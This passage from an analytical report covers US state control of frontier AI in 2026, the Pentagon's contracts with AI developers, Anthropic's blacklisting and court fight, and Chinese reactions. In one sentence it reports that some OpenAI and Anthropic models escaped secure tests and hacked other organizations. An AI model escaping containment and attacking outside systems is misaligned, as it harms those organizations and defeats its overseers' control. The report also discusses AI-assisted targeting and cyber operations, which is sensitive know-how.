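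The missiles in the table belonged to the state and had no civilian use, yet American and Russian inspectors could count them at each other's bases. Lockheed, a private company, built the F-117, but the public did not learn about it until years after its first flight.

State ownership alarms a rival mainly because it could speed up development. A government can pool chips and researchers that companies would not share with one another, and it no longer has to persuade a reluctant supplier. The rival could then have less warning, though it could have more if the government merged several competing projects and chose to go slowly.

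Secrecy hides the evidence a rival would need to be reassured about the project. It also tends to be incomplete. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that nobody could hide a vast data center, but what happens inside is much easier to hide. The rival would then know that a large secret project existed without knowing its purpose, and would probably assume the worst, as Soviet analysts did about the Space Shuttle, which was much less secret.

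A military purpose is the most direct threat. The armed forces can also adapt a commercial model later, but a military program leaves fewer innocent explanations. Secrecy seems to damage reassurance more than state ownership or military purpose does, because a rival that can inspect a state-owned or even a military project can at least find out how dangerous it is.

### The United States in late 2026

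The United States is at several points on the scale of state involvement set out earlier. Companies own the frontier models, and some adapt them for classified networks. The government increasingly influences when companies release their models. This is soft nationalization, in which the state gains control through contracts, rules and pressure without taking ownership.

The US government has long controlled defense contractors in this way. According to Bostrom, it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own employees in their factories, blocks unwelcome foreign investors, and can use the Defense Production Act to force them to put its orders first. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could go further with AI, using the act to claim so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers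 dispute whether this would be legal.

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to apply AI to science, is the closest thing to a state project. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, to double American scientific productivity in ten years. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* notes that the administration presents it as this generation's Manhattan Project. The program brings together the department's 17 national laboratories, companies and universities, according to Argonne National Laboratory, one of the 17. CoinGeek, citing the news agency UPI, reports that Japan joined as the first foreign partner and would pay $500 million of a $1 billion budget, and that the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons is taking part. With a foreign partner and public announcements, the program is far less secretive than the Manhattan Project was, although other partners would be more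 likely to reassure China than Japan, a close American ally.

The government's dealings with AI companies have become more secretive. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release (PPC Land, 2026). The White House finished the rules in August but had still not published them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the rules give the government a 30-day preview of new models, and both the tests and the thresholds that trigger a review are classified. Cheaper "open" models are exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker,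 2026) reports that the companies and the White House were working together on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress complained that the strategy was improvised.

The review had an obvious safety reason. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that some of their models had escaped from secure tests and hacked other organizations. There was also a reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could help people cheat. But China would still see the American government getting each new model up to a month before everyone else, and officials could use that month to repair American software or to attack Chinese software. Because the rules are secret, China cannot check whether they forbid such attacks.

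The White House Accord on Super Intelligence points away from government control. Trump signed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on September 29, 2026. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official name for all AI.) The one-page accord asks for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes it as voluntary.

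The accord is some evidence that the president did not want to take over the companies, since a run of alarming accidents gave him an excuse to do so and he chose self-regulation instead. But its reported terms concern safety and do not limit military use, and nothing in them would stop a later takeover. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal center for AI safety, an independent part of the Commerce Department, had begun to report informally to a White House office. This small change brings the testing of civilian models closer to the president.

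### How Chinese commentators reacted

Beijing does not appear to have made any prominent official reply to the commission's 2024 proposal. Chinese commentators did respond to the Genesis Mission, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project did not seem to frighten them.

Li Yan directs an institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) sees the program as clearly aimed at China but doubts that it will work. He considers the Manhattan Project name little more than a political slogan. The Manhattan Project had to solve a fixed set of physics and engineering problems, he argues, whereas AI advances in many places at once and no country can monopolize it. He also points to cuts in American research funding, an aging power grid and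 the difficulty of getting laboratories and companies to share their data.

Zhang Zhipeng (2025), in the *South China Morning Post* article *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, treats the mission as a sign of weakness. In the 1940s, Zhang writes, the American government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents. Now it has to ask companies for access to their technology, and the order makes spending "subject to available appropriations" six times. Zhang calls Washington a tenant where it used to be an owner. This is close to the hopeful view that civilian control reassures rivals, but Zhang expresses contempt rather than relief at Washington's dependence on companies.

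China launched its own AI system for scientific research on December 23, 2025, a month after the Genesis order. It draws on the national supercomputing network and can do research without human supervision, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). China had probably started building the system before the order, since engineers could hardly have built it in a month, although the timing makes the launch look like a response.

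Both commentators wrote in English for foreign readers, and an analyst at a state think tank has reason to belittle an American program whatever officials say in private. They were also judging a public, thinly funded science program that depends on companies. Their calm is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a secret, well-funded program to build AGI.

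## How closely do US frontier developers now work with the military?

Zhang's description of Washington as a tenant of its AI companies fits the Genesis Mission better than it fits the Pentagon. Since 2024, the leading American developers have dropped their bans on military work, signed defense contracts and put their models on classified networks. When Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model, the government tried to bar it from federal business and replaced most of its classified work within about six months.

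### From bans to contracts

OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to supply AI for weapons or some kinds of surveillance, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites both reversals as evidence of how far the industry has moved from its early commitments.

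Little military work followed at first. In late 2024, Fortune (2024) still described the armed forces' use of generative AI as mostly small projects and tests. Anthropic, which later became known for refusing the Pentagon, was one of the first developers to get involved. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the company passed an 18-month vetting process to get a Top Secret facility clearance.

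The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for "agentic" systems, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. Albon (2025) writes in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that officials did not say which missions the systems would support, though the department had earlier mentioned intelligence analysis, logistics, data collection and campaign planning.

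The contracts paid each company at most $200 million over two years, which is not much for businesses of this size. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Defense Department had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that did.

### What the Pentagon bought

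The Intercept sued the government for the contracts and received more than 400 heavily redacted pages. The pages show that the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. These prototypes became the basis for the tools that now run on classified networks.

Under the contracts, the Pentagon may give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies, in turn, advise the Pentagon on strategy and tell it how well their models perform and what the next ones might do. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

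One stated purpose is to refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This weakens Hickey's argument that military and civilian progress stay separate because developers design their products for civilians. A developer that receives the military's test data can also improve its models on military tasks. The released pages do not show whether any of these improvements reach the models the public uses.

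OpenAI's contract went further in February 2026, when the company agreed to work on classified networks. An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help its personnel use the system. They can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received from Google and xAI, although it was still waiting for their classified agreements.

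Another clause led to a public argument over what OpenAI had signed. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), one document listed "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, which the Pentagon had proposed in a draft. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company.

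Neither side has released the final version. The February 27 amendment keeps the heading about mission models, but the government redacted the text beneath it. The episode is fairly strong evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. Even American reporters with a court case and a legal right to the documents could not establish what the contract said, and a Chinese analyst would have less to go on.

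### Office work and war

The most widely used military AI service does fairly routine work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and about 40% of them used it within five months. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified information, and OpenAI's version is meant for tasks such as planning, logistics, policy papers and travel forms.

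GenAI.mil may not do these jobs very well. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official who pays for Claude at home said that 20 minutes with it achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to an email inbox or let the official build agents. Another official requires staff to put all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. A rival that counted users would overestimate how much the portal adds to American military power.

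The classified systems have fewer users but matter more. Palantir, a defense software company, supplies the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and helps commanders combine intelligence and select targets. The system ran on Claude until 2026. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he did not know.

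The May 2026 agreements then brought eight companies onto the classified networks. Some of the companies had no formal contract when the Pentagon announced the deals, the Miami Herald reported, and the department would not say how much it was paying. That week hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, because they would have no way of knowing about harmful uses. A similar protest had persuaded Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but this time the company went ahead.

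### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, setting out the facts that neither side contested.

Anthropic had always been a willing supplier, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but the software did not enforce these limits. The military's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything.

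The argument started in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws.

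On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. As Lin later observed, the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

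Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

OpenAI reached its own classified deal within hours (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force" (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*). These limits sounded much like the ones for which the government had just punished Anthropic. But OpenAI published only parts of the contract, and The Intercept's reporters concluded that the wording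 still allowed whatever the government considered legal.

Altman soon called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). After a public backlash, the two sides agreed on stronger language about surveillance, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. One of the companies in the May agreements also obtained a clause on human oversight of autonomous missions, a person familiar with it told The Commercial Dispatch. The Pentagon was evidently willing to put some limits in writing, but by its own account it would not accept a supplier that could decide how far those limits applied.

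Hegseth's formal finding that Anthropic was a supply chain risk is dated March 3. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied this designation to an American company. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum supporting the finding, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." No agreement followed. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

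### Two courts

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own model consisted of a four-page memorandum, and the government had already backed away from its main claim, that the company could access a deployed model through a hidden "backdoor".

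The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 in a case about the second law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges thought it reasonable to exclude a company that refused to allow certain military uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) has the longest extracts from the opinion.

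| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defense purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
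| Result | Lin struck down the first designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The rulings conflict less on the law than on the facts. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older provision, which covers a narrower set of risks. The majority held that under the 2018 act the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so an honest company can be a supply-chain risk. But the two courts gave incompatible explanations of the government's motive.

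The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought there also had to be some deception for the 2018 act to apply. She wrote that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying Hegseth and being called a threat.

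On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced whether it would rehear the case by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

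Meanwhile the Pentagon went on replacing Claude. In March it had told its offices to remove the model within 180 days, a deadline that fell at the start of September. On September 10 Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, including everything on Maven, and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael, who had led the dispute with Anthropic and so had reason to praise the replacements, also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

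Anthropic's break with the military was never complete. On April 7 the company announced Mythos, which the Commerce Department's export order later covered, and offered government partners access to it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects American military networks, began to deploy Mythos that month. Five weeks earlier, Michael's memorandum had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

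### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters elect a president to command the armed forces, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues more calmly that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier on which missions depend should not keep control over lawful uses of its product.

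Some of the Pentagon's critics share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to decide questions of warfare that are a state's responsibility. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The Pentagon also denied planning the uses Anthropic had ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI.

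The other arguments concern reliability. Michael recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders suggested that the military could phone them for an exception to one of the limits. An officer under missile attack would have no time for that. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a secret operation, which press reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Michael wrote that the executive's question made officials wonder whether the company would disable its software. Amodei later assured them that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

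Lin found the fear of a mid-battle shutdown groundless, because Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The appeals judges looked further ahead, reasoning that the military will need new models to keep up and that each one will reflect whatever Anthropic trains into it. They wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The government's lawyer had made a similar point in May, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

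After the split, Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model for its classified work. Even without a dispute, he said, that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. They are much weaker reasons for forbidding every defense contractor to buy Claude for its own accountants. The D.C. Circuit defended only the narrower exclusion, reasoning that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

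The democratic argument also depends on the law keeping up with the technology. If a new kind of surveillance is lawful only because legislators have never considered it, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision with the executive branch, at least until Congress acts.

### What a refusal is worth to a rival

Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal in the strict sense, because a developer that only pretended to be independent would probably have signed. The company knew the threatened penalty two days before it refused. It later estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense-related customers and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Its own Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The refusal may have won Anthropic admirers among customers and staff, but the company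 could hardly have counted on them to cover such a loss.

But a rival state needs evidence about the American government, which Anthropic's refusal does not provide. Officials responded to the refusal by insisting on access for every lawful purpose, threatening to compel the company, and then trying to punish it as a warning to others. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that this administration will not let a supplier limit what the armed forces do with AI.

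Anthropic's two limits would not have protected China. One covers only surveillance of Americans. The other covers weapons that kill without human control, and Anthropic defended it partly by arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough, a reason that may stop applying as models improve. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and intelligence analysis all along, and the military used Claude to help plan a war during the dispute. Even if Anthropic had won every point, its model could still have contributed to most of what a rival fears from a decisive strategic advantage.

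The refusal also did little to slow the military. Claude stayed in use during the phase-out, while OpenAI, Google and xAI prepared to replace it. In terms of the earlier worked example, the refusal removed almost none of an aggressive state's chance of domination.

Only a joint refusal would remove much more, and punishing one company makes that less likely. Suppose four leading developers each have an independent 50% chance of refusing some military use. The chance that all four refuse is about 6%. If seeing Anthropic punished cuts each company's chance to 25%, the chance of a joint refusal falls to 0.4%. The companies' decisions are not actually independent, because they watch one another, and a shared standard could make joint refusal more likely. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies signed agreements.

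Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made the same argument to the appeals court, saying the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. If these fears are justified, refusals will be rarer and will do more harm to the companies that make them. A refusal would then be better evidence of a company's independence, but rival states could rely less on companies refusing.

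The courts offer a different kind of reassurance. A federal judge blocked a presidential order on national security, and the government complied enough that civilian agencies could use Claude again. China's leaders face no comparable check at home and may underrate this one. But Judge Lin protected Anthropic's right to refuse and to speak. She stated that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, and no court has ordered the military to respect a developer's limits. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need for AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

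The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. This may not show restraint, because Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, so he had little need to compel Anthropic. Mythos came closer to being irreplaceable, but Anthropic cooperated willingly in that case. It is still unknown what Washington would do if the armed forces badly wanted a model that had no substitute and its developer refused to provide it.

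## How has China read the ties between US developers and the Pentagon?

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Chinese military researchers took the program as a measure of American power, even though its developer, DeepMind, was a London company whose founders had said that the terms of its sale to Google ruled out military use. The contracts that American developers later signed with the Pentagon may therefore have damaged Chinese trust less than they otherwise would have.

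### The Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo

The evidence for this reaction comes from Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a Columbia University doctoral thesis from March 2025. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to find out whether AlphaGo changed what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote about.

Interest in AI was already rising, so comparing counts from before and after the match would have shown little about its effect. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines cases the event did not affect, weighted so that together they track the affected case before the event. The researcher treats any gap that opens afterwards as the event's effect. Suppose military papers on AI and a weighted blend of other subjects had both grown from 100 to 140 papers a year before AlphaGo. If the blend then reached 160 and AI reached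 260, the estimated effect would be 100 extra papers a year.

Xiao found a significant increase in PLA publications on military AI and calls AlphaGo's release a "Sputnik moment" for China. Xiao also read the texts more closely and confirmed that military authors treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American strength in AI.

The number of papers measures attention, not fear. The method also can't separate AlphaGo's effect from that of other events that affected only AI at about the same time. At the time, the Pentagon was promoting AI and autonomous systems as its next military edge, and the White House published reports on the future of AI in October 2016. Xiao's reading of the texts helps because it ties the authors' interest to DeepMind itself.

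An army can count a company's abilities as national abilities without believing that the government controls the company. American analysts did much the same. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described AlphaGo as a prominent demonstration of how sophisticated American AI was. A country whose companies can build such a program can probably build a military one too, whoever employs the engineers. AlphaGo therefore affected Chinese beliefs about what the United States could do. It did not show whether an American company might refuse its government or slow it down, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ten years later.

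### What Chinese officials have said

Beijing already strongly distrusted American military plans before that dispute. In November 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a white paper on arms control that accuses "a certain country", which can only be the United States, of abandoning two arms control treaties and of seeking "absolute security" through Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. The white paper also alleges that this country deliberately blurs the line between missile defense and strategic offense. Officials who see a missile shield this way are unlikely to be much reassured when Washington calls an AI model commercial or defensive.

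China had issued similar white papers in 1995 and 2005. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, the 2025 version is the first with a full chapter on emerging fields, which covers AI, outer space, cyberspace and technology controls. The white paper also reports that international chemical weapons inspectors had made 701 visits to China by the end of 2024, 508 of them to civilian industrial sites. Chinese officials cite these visits as proof of good conduct, so they evidently accept that foreign inspections make civilian factories easier to trust.

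Three months later, the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of power grids, utilities and sensitive networks in China and other adversary countries. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, the tools would look for software flaws that the United States could exploit in a conflict. The Financial Times described negotiations rather than a working system, but few uses of commercial AI would worry a rival more.

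In early March, a reporter from Shenzhen TV asked the Foreign Ministry about the story. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the United States had been attacking China's critical infrastructure, and planting access for later use, since before AI existed. Mao added that Washington now even asked major technology companies to "directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets". She said China had raised its concern through several channels and would take all necessary measures to protect itself. The ministry published the answer as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). The title describes attacks already under way, whereas the story reported talks. In 2024, American agencies had accused Chinese state hackers of planting access for later use in the same way.

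Mao's complaint is about the US government, which gives the companies their tasks. On this account, private ownership neither protects China nor creates the danger, since the hostile operations came first.

On March 11, China's Defense Ministry answered a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and about the American operations in Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, condemned unrestricted military use of AI, using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, and giving algorithms the power to decide who lives and dies. He also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) reports that he warned the world of the film *The Terminator* could one day come true.

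"Absolute military dominance" is close to what Western analysts call a decisive strategic advantage, so at least one official has publicly connected American military AI with the fear of such an advantage. His objections also go well beyond the two limits Anthropic was defending, neither of which concerned other countries' sovereignty.

Chinese officials have not asked the United States to keep AI out of its armed forces. In June Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend. *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, lists his requests, which include human control of all weapon systems at all times and a governance framework open to every country. China could hardly ask for more, because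 it develops military AI with the help of its own civilian companies. Beijing has therefore never publicly said that civilian control would reassure it.

Russia's view of these ties is much less well documented. The reported reconnaissance tools would give Russia a similar reason to worry if its networks were among the other targets. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but that was long before American developers signed their current contracts.

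### Commentators and scholars

Chinese commentators wrote a great deal about Anthropic in the weeks after its break with the Pentagon. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveys articles from social media and from official and semi-official outlets. It doesn't give the number of articles or the selection method, so it can show which arguments were circulating but not how common each was.

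Many of the writers enjoyed Anthropic's trouble. The company had cut off Chinese firms, and its chief executive had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Several commentators blamed American developers for their own predicament, arguing that they had strengthened the state's claim to control AI by presenting it as vital to national security to win government partnerships and favorable rules.

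Others concluded that a company's limits on military use cannot last once the armed forces depend on its technology. In their view, a developer may choose whether to work for the military but has no say in how the military uses the product. Some cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause training whenever a model reached set danger thresholds. This is a weak example because that commitment concerned the safety of new models, not their military use.

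US officials often warn that Chinese companies are untrustworthy because Chinese law obliges them to help the state, including its intelligence services. Chinese commentators applied the same reasoning to American AI, asking why anyone should trust it if Washington could compel access to it.

None of the Chinese commentators in the Atlantic Council's account counted Anthropic's refusal in America's favor. They paid more attention to the company's punishment, which they took as proof that the state would win. A few months earlier, Zhang Zhipeng's writing on the Genesis Mission had made Washington look dependent on its own AI companies. The dispute may have convinced some Chinese observers that the companies were weaker than they had seemed. But different people wrote these pieces about different programs, so the contrast is only suggestive.

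The state newspaper China Daily interviewed two Chinese scholars for Yang's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (2026). Jiang Tianjiao, a research fellow at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that language models such as Claude are not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, which was also Anthropic's position. He expected the Pentagon's demands to fuel an arms race. He also warned that once a government forces militarization, the line between the commercial and military sectors can become increasingly blurred, and security reviews may become purely cosmetic. This warning suggests that Jiang, at least, does not see American companies as having always been an arm of the state, which would mean that there was still some trust to lose.

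Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing companies for keeping their safeguards encourages the rest of the industry to put contracts before limits. He added that AI is not a weapon that inspectors can easily count, and that commercial confidentiality and national security secrecy hinder outside checks. Commercial confidentiality is an obstacle because private companies develop the AI.

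The most detailed Chinese analysis is *Drawing the Line*, which Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published in June 2026, after the Pentagon brought eight companies onto its classified networks. The center argues that using so many suppliers keeps the Pentagon from depending on any one of them and also takes away each company's power to enforce its own rules.

The center uses Google as an example. According to press reports, Google's classified contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The contract also includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. The center concludes that companies' published principles may not become verifiable limits on a classified network. It finds a similar gap in the United States, where journalists, researchers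 and even some members of Congress struggle to learn how the military uses the models.

The center also describes the scale of military use. A Pentagon official said in May that the Maven Smart System had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. The administration has asked Congress to raise the budget of a Pentagon group working on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. A Chinese military planner would probably find these figures more alarming than the wording of Google's contract.

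The analysis is mostly calm, however. It says the public evidence is insufficient to blame AI for the strike on the Iranian school. It also concedes the Pentagon's argument that company limits could hand security decisions to firms with no democratic mandate. It draws heavily on American announcements, congressional testimony and Western news reports. The openness of American politics thus gave Chinese scholars a fairly accurate picture of the ties between developers and the military, but not a reassuring one.

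### How much these reactions prove

Beijing had good reasons to condemn the Pentagon whether or not it felt threatened. The condemnation made Washington look reckless, appealed to other members of the United Nations and drew attention away from China's own military AI. It is therefore weak evidence of alarm. For example, if an alarmed Chinese government would have made such statements 95% of the time and an unworried one 85% of the time, an observer who put the chance of alarm at 50% beforehand should raise it to only about 53%.

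Some of the statements also repeated old positions. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and undermine mutual trust. OpenAI still banned military uses of its models at that time. The complaint that American companies were being drawn into military AI work was new in March 2026.

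The commentary has similar weaknesses. The Atlantic Council thinks it shows how the Chinese political apparatus wants domestic audiences to see the dispute. The two scholars spoke to a state newspaper that publishes in English for foreigners. Their arguments may be sincere, and some are good, but they are not an assessment by China's leaders or intelligence services. Even within their own government, Soviet officials repeatedly claimed that the United States was making biological weapons, though some probably knew this was false.

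Even if Chinese alarm really did rise, it would be hard to attribute the rise to the companies, because the American operations in Venezuela and Iran came at about the same time as the dispute with Anthropic. Those operations would have worried Beijing even if the military had planned them without any AI.

Mazarr observes that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition, with no decisive moment approaching, which also suggests limited alarm. He adds that they see long-term advantages in open models, which may be less powerful but could spread Chinese AI around the world. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng takes a similar line in *China's AI Strategy*. He portrays the United States as chasing "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass human abilities, almost as a form of divine enlightenment, and hopes for a world that relies on cheap Chinese AI instead. People who believe this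 have little reason to support a preventive attack, although they may still think Washington wants to dominate them.

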